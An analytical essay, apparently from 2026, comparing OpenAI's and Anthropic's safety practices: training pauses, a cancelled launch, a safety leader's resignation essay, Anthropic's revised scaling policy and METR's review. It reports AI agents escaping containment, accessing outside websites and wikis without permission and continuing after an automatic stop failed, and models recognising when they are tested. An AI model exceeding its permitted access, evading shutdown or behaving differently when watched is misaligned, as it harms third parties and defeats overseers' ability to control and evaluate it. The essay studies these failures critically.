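OpenAI could follow most of its own written rules and still lose control of a model that no customer had used, because its Preparedness Framework restricted development only at the "Critical" level. OpenAI did not say that any model was close to that level until August.

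OpenAI asked METR to investigate and began searching its own records for other cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) links to several of its reports on what followed. OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had told the operators of six Australian government websites that its agents had accessed them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed were OpenAI's had edited its wikis without approval and tried to exploit one of its tools. It said their traffic might also have contributed to a partial outage in May. If so, the problem began before the Hugging Face incident. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions by early October.

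OpenAI deserves some credit for the search, because a company that wanted to limit its embarrassment would have looked less hard. But the search also shows how much OpenAI's monitoring had missed, since the company had to read months of old records to learn where its agents had been.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. It also tightened its safeguards. Containment failed again in September, when the agent described earlier got online and the automatic stop didn't work. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

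During that second pause, OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. It did so on the eve of its annual developer conference, when the absence of a new model would be obvious.

The cancelled launch is better evidence of a working safety culture than either pause. OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached customers, which is what a launch gate is for. It paused only after its containment had failed, and the second pause came about a month after it announced the first. Still, both pauses interrupted the company's most valuable work, so they were more than gestures. They don't show whether OpenAI would stop for months, or in response to a warning that had not yet led to an incident.

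### Robinson's argument against trial and error

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team for part of his three and a half years at the company. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. This experience put him in a strong position to judge how OpenAI's written process worked in practice.

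Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". But an organisation that finds its problems by running into them is certain to have occasional failures, and he thinks that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". A faulty chatbot might give bad advice, but Robinson asks readers to imagine agents that never sleep and that lock up hospitals' computers as ransomware gangs do.

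He also doubts that the companies would know in advance which models were dangerous. The industry's measures of whether a model shares human values are coarse, he writes, and a model that does well on a safety test may behave differently in use. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational but detailed account in Chinese, says this is partly because models can recognise when someone is testing them. It also says that Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's parent foundation in September. Christiano had warned of a real risk that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

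Robinson wants frontier developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. At OpenAI, he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running reactors without a meltdown, or helping a financial system grow without collapse. He wants companies to borrow this expertise. He also wants them to develop a new science for making sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, before they build much more capable ones.

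Robinson says he didn't stay and push for this because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He describes these colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He thinks the problem is that the company goes straight from one launch to the next, and he doesn't expect it to slow down by itself. He concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside.

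This conclusion is consistent with his claim that the problem goes deeper than particular rules or new laws, if outside pressure has only a limited role. A regulator or an insurer can make rushing expensive, which gives staff time to plan, but it can't supply the habits and expertise they need to use that time well.

The Hugging Face incident and the September failure support his claim that safeguards repaired after one failure can fail again. His claim about missing experience is weaker because it rests on whom he happened to meet, and a large company may well have employed a few such people in security or operations. But if he never met any of them while overseeing a dozen safety reports, they can't have had much influence on launches. OpenAI could easily answer this point by publishing how many of its safety staff have worked in aviation, nuclear power or similar fields.

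Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. Ifeng quotes people online who want everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't necessarily count against him, since anyone who still owned OpenAI shares would lose money if the essay hurt the company. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and wrote that he alone decided to speak out. The essay appeared two days after OpenAI confirmed the three dismissals described earlier, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between them and his resignation.

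### OpenAI's reply and the case for gradual release

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also listed changes under way, including better security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that catches worrying behaviour earlier in training.

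The pauses and the cancelled launch support the second part of this reply. The first part is hard to reconcile with the summer's events, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were evidently too capable for OpenAI to secure at the time. Pusateri also didn't address Robinson's main complaint about the culture, that safety staff lack time to think.

OpenAI made a serious case for gradual release in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single sudden moment, and saw this as a reason to practise by being extremely cautious with weaker systems. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz praised the document's clarity but strongly disagreed with several of its key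 assumptions.

Experience supports part of OpenAI's argument. Millions of users will find faults that no tester thought of. They found within days that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic, and OpenAI quickly withdrew it. A company that kept its models secret until it was sure of them would eventually release a much bigger change all at once, giving everyone else less time to adapt.

The older industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works at OpenAI, said in response to Robinson that in a few years AI had gone through a change like aviation's from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. Aviation's accidents did great harm, but the industry had decades to learn from them. Barak's comparison explains why OpenAI has no finished rulebook to copy. It also supports Robinson's argument, because a field that doesn't have decades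 to learn from accidents has more reason to plan.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious failure that would do $10 million of damage, so the expected damage is $2 million. The developer learns enough from each model to halve the chance of failure for the next one, but each new model could do three times as much damage as the last. By the eighth model, the chance of failure has fallen to about 0.16%, but a failure would do nearly $22 billion of damage, so the expected damage has risen to about $34 million. If the developer had instead cut the chance by three-quarters each time, the expected damage would have fallen.

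So gradual release works while a company learns faster than the possible damage grows. Nobody has measured either rate for frontier AI. Joshua Achiam left OpenAI in July after almost nine years. According to 华尔街见闻, he agreed with Robinson's central criticism and said that safety practices that were good enough a year ago could no longer prevent serious accidents. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said that gradual release might have made sense in the days of GPT-3 (2020). A well-known poster called roon told Brundage that he had nothing to regret because iterative deployment had been a huge success.

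Both can be right about different periods. The case for gradual release also depends on failures being small, easy to notice and reversible. The Hugging Face incident did not reliably meet any of these conditions, and it happened before any release.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. This commitment was unusually strong because it did not depend on what competitors did.

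Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also committed to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

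Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests for dangerous abilities were less clear-cut than it had hoped, so there could be models that nobody could show to be either dangerous or safe. Governments had moved away from regulation. Some of the safeguards planned for the most powerful models, such as protecting them from the best-equipped state hackers, might be impossible for one company without government help. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, put in charge of the policy in 2024, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to keep commitments while competitors raced ahead.

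Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the new reports but told *Time* that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. NASA's engineers drifted in a similar way when they compared each damaged flight with the previous one.

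Another objection to the change is that a promise to pause matters only when competitors are moving ahead and pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it faced those conditions. Anthropic did so openly, before breaking the promise, and gave reasons that readers can examine, which is much better than how OpenAI handled its 20% compute commitment. But anyone who relied on the original promise, including staff who joined because of it, got less than they expected.

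Whether the argument about competitors is right depends on the length of the pause. OpenAI stopped important work twice in two months without asking others to join, and released new frontier models in November. Anthropic accepted a delay of more than a month to protect its models from theft. One company can evidently manage a short pause on its own. A year-long pause would give customers and researchers time to move to a rival, and Anthropic would lose much of its influence over how others behave. The 2023 promise had no time limit, so it covered both short and long pauses. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise to stop for, say, 60 days after a serious warning, and made only longer pauses depend on its rivals.

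Constantin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down, and that Altman has backed the plan. Amodei's call is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning in February. That reasoning will be tested if the other companies agree to slow down and Anthropic has to do its part.

### A disabled safeguard and METR's review

Robinson's essay was mainly about OpenAI, but it also mentioned a failure at Anthropic, which had disclosed that a configuration error switched off one of its safeguards. How serious such an error is depends on how long the safeguard was off, what the model was doing in the meantime, and whether a monitor detected the problem or somebody found it by luck.

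Even described in general terms, the error shows that a safeguard can stop working without anyone at Anthropic being reckless or in favour of speed. This supports Robinson's case for several layers of protection. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the error, and other developers can now check their own settings.

METR looked at Anthropic's safeguards more broadly in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct.

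METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

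METR's agreement covers the models of July 2026. The conclusion rests on those models' limited capabilities, so it expires as capabilities improve. If it rested mostly on Anthropic's safeguards, they might also protect people from the next model. Anthropic has to make the argument again for each more capable model, using methods that its own reviewer doubts.

The review is also the best example so far of what Anthropic's policy change gave outsiders in return. METR saw unpublished material, disagreed with important parts of Anthropic's reasoning, and published its criticism a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public. But METR's role was only advisory, so its review didn't oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

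### How the two companies compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership decisions | Refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute; in 2026 paused training twice and cancelled a launch | Withdrew its promise to pause alone, and explained why; delayed training to protect models from theft |
| Resources | Promised 20% and delivered far less, according to people close to the team | Made no comparable public promise about compute |
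| Response to failure | Searched old records, notified those affected and changed its procedures, after safeguards had failed at least twice | Disclosed that an error had switched off a safeguard |
| Openness | Published reports on misbehaving models and let outside assessors in; dismissed the employee who was METR's contact | Published its risk assessment and gave METR extra material, some of which supported METR's criticism |

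Anthropic looks more open about its commitments because it announced that it was lowering its standard instead of quietly missing it. OpenAI's record is worse but has recently improved. In 2024 its leaders answered a safety complaint with a general statement. In 2026 they stopped valuable work, though only after a public incident, and then introduced the new procedures in November.

The comparison on resources is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because OpenAI promised a specific number and people could therefore find out that it broke the promise. A company that never gives a number can't fail in this way, so Anthropic's clean record on this point is not evidence that it spends a larger share of its compute on safety than OpenAI does, though it may well do so.

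Outsiders have also heard much more about OpenAI's internal disputes than about Anthropic's. OpenAI has lost more senior safety staff, and its boardroom fight in 2023 produced memos and witnesses. Some of OpenAI's best-known critics also have ties to Anthropic, its main rival. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker relied partly on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI before he left and co-founded Anthropic. The notes may be accurate, but nobody has published a similar collection from inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, criticised both on quitting, saying they were "gambling with our lives", according to Bot Mutiny.

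### What outsiders can't find out

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute its safety researchers get now. The figures for the Superalignment team came out only after the team was disbanded, from people who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. A similar shortfall at either company today could stay secret for a year or more.

Outsiders also cannot tell how often leaders at either company have overruled serious doubts or acted on them, because refused requests and quiet delays rarely become public. They mostly hear about dramatic events, such as a resignation, a break-in or a cancelled launch, and a company's ordinary decisions may be better or worse than these events suggest.

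Incident counts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI has disclosed far more cases of agents acting without permission than Anthropic has. Its models may misbehave more, its containment may be weaker, or it may have searched more thoroughly, spending more than $500,000 a day. An equally thorough search at Anthropic would help distinguish these explanations, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are a reason not to treat a lack of reports as good news.

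It is hardest to learn how the models would behave if nobody were testing them, and the companies may know little more about this than the public. 华尔街见闻 reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, had so little time with a version of Astra, and the model was so often aware that it was being tested, that its good behaviour in the tests was not evidence either way about whether it was aligned. OpenAI could have given Apollo more time by delaying the launch.
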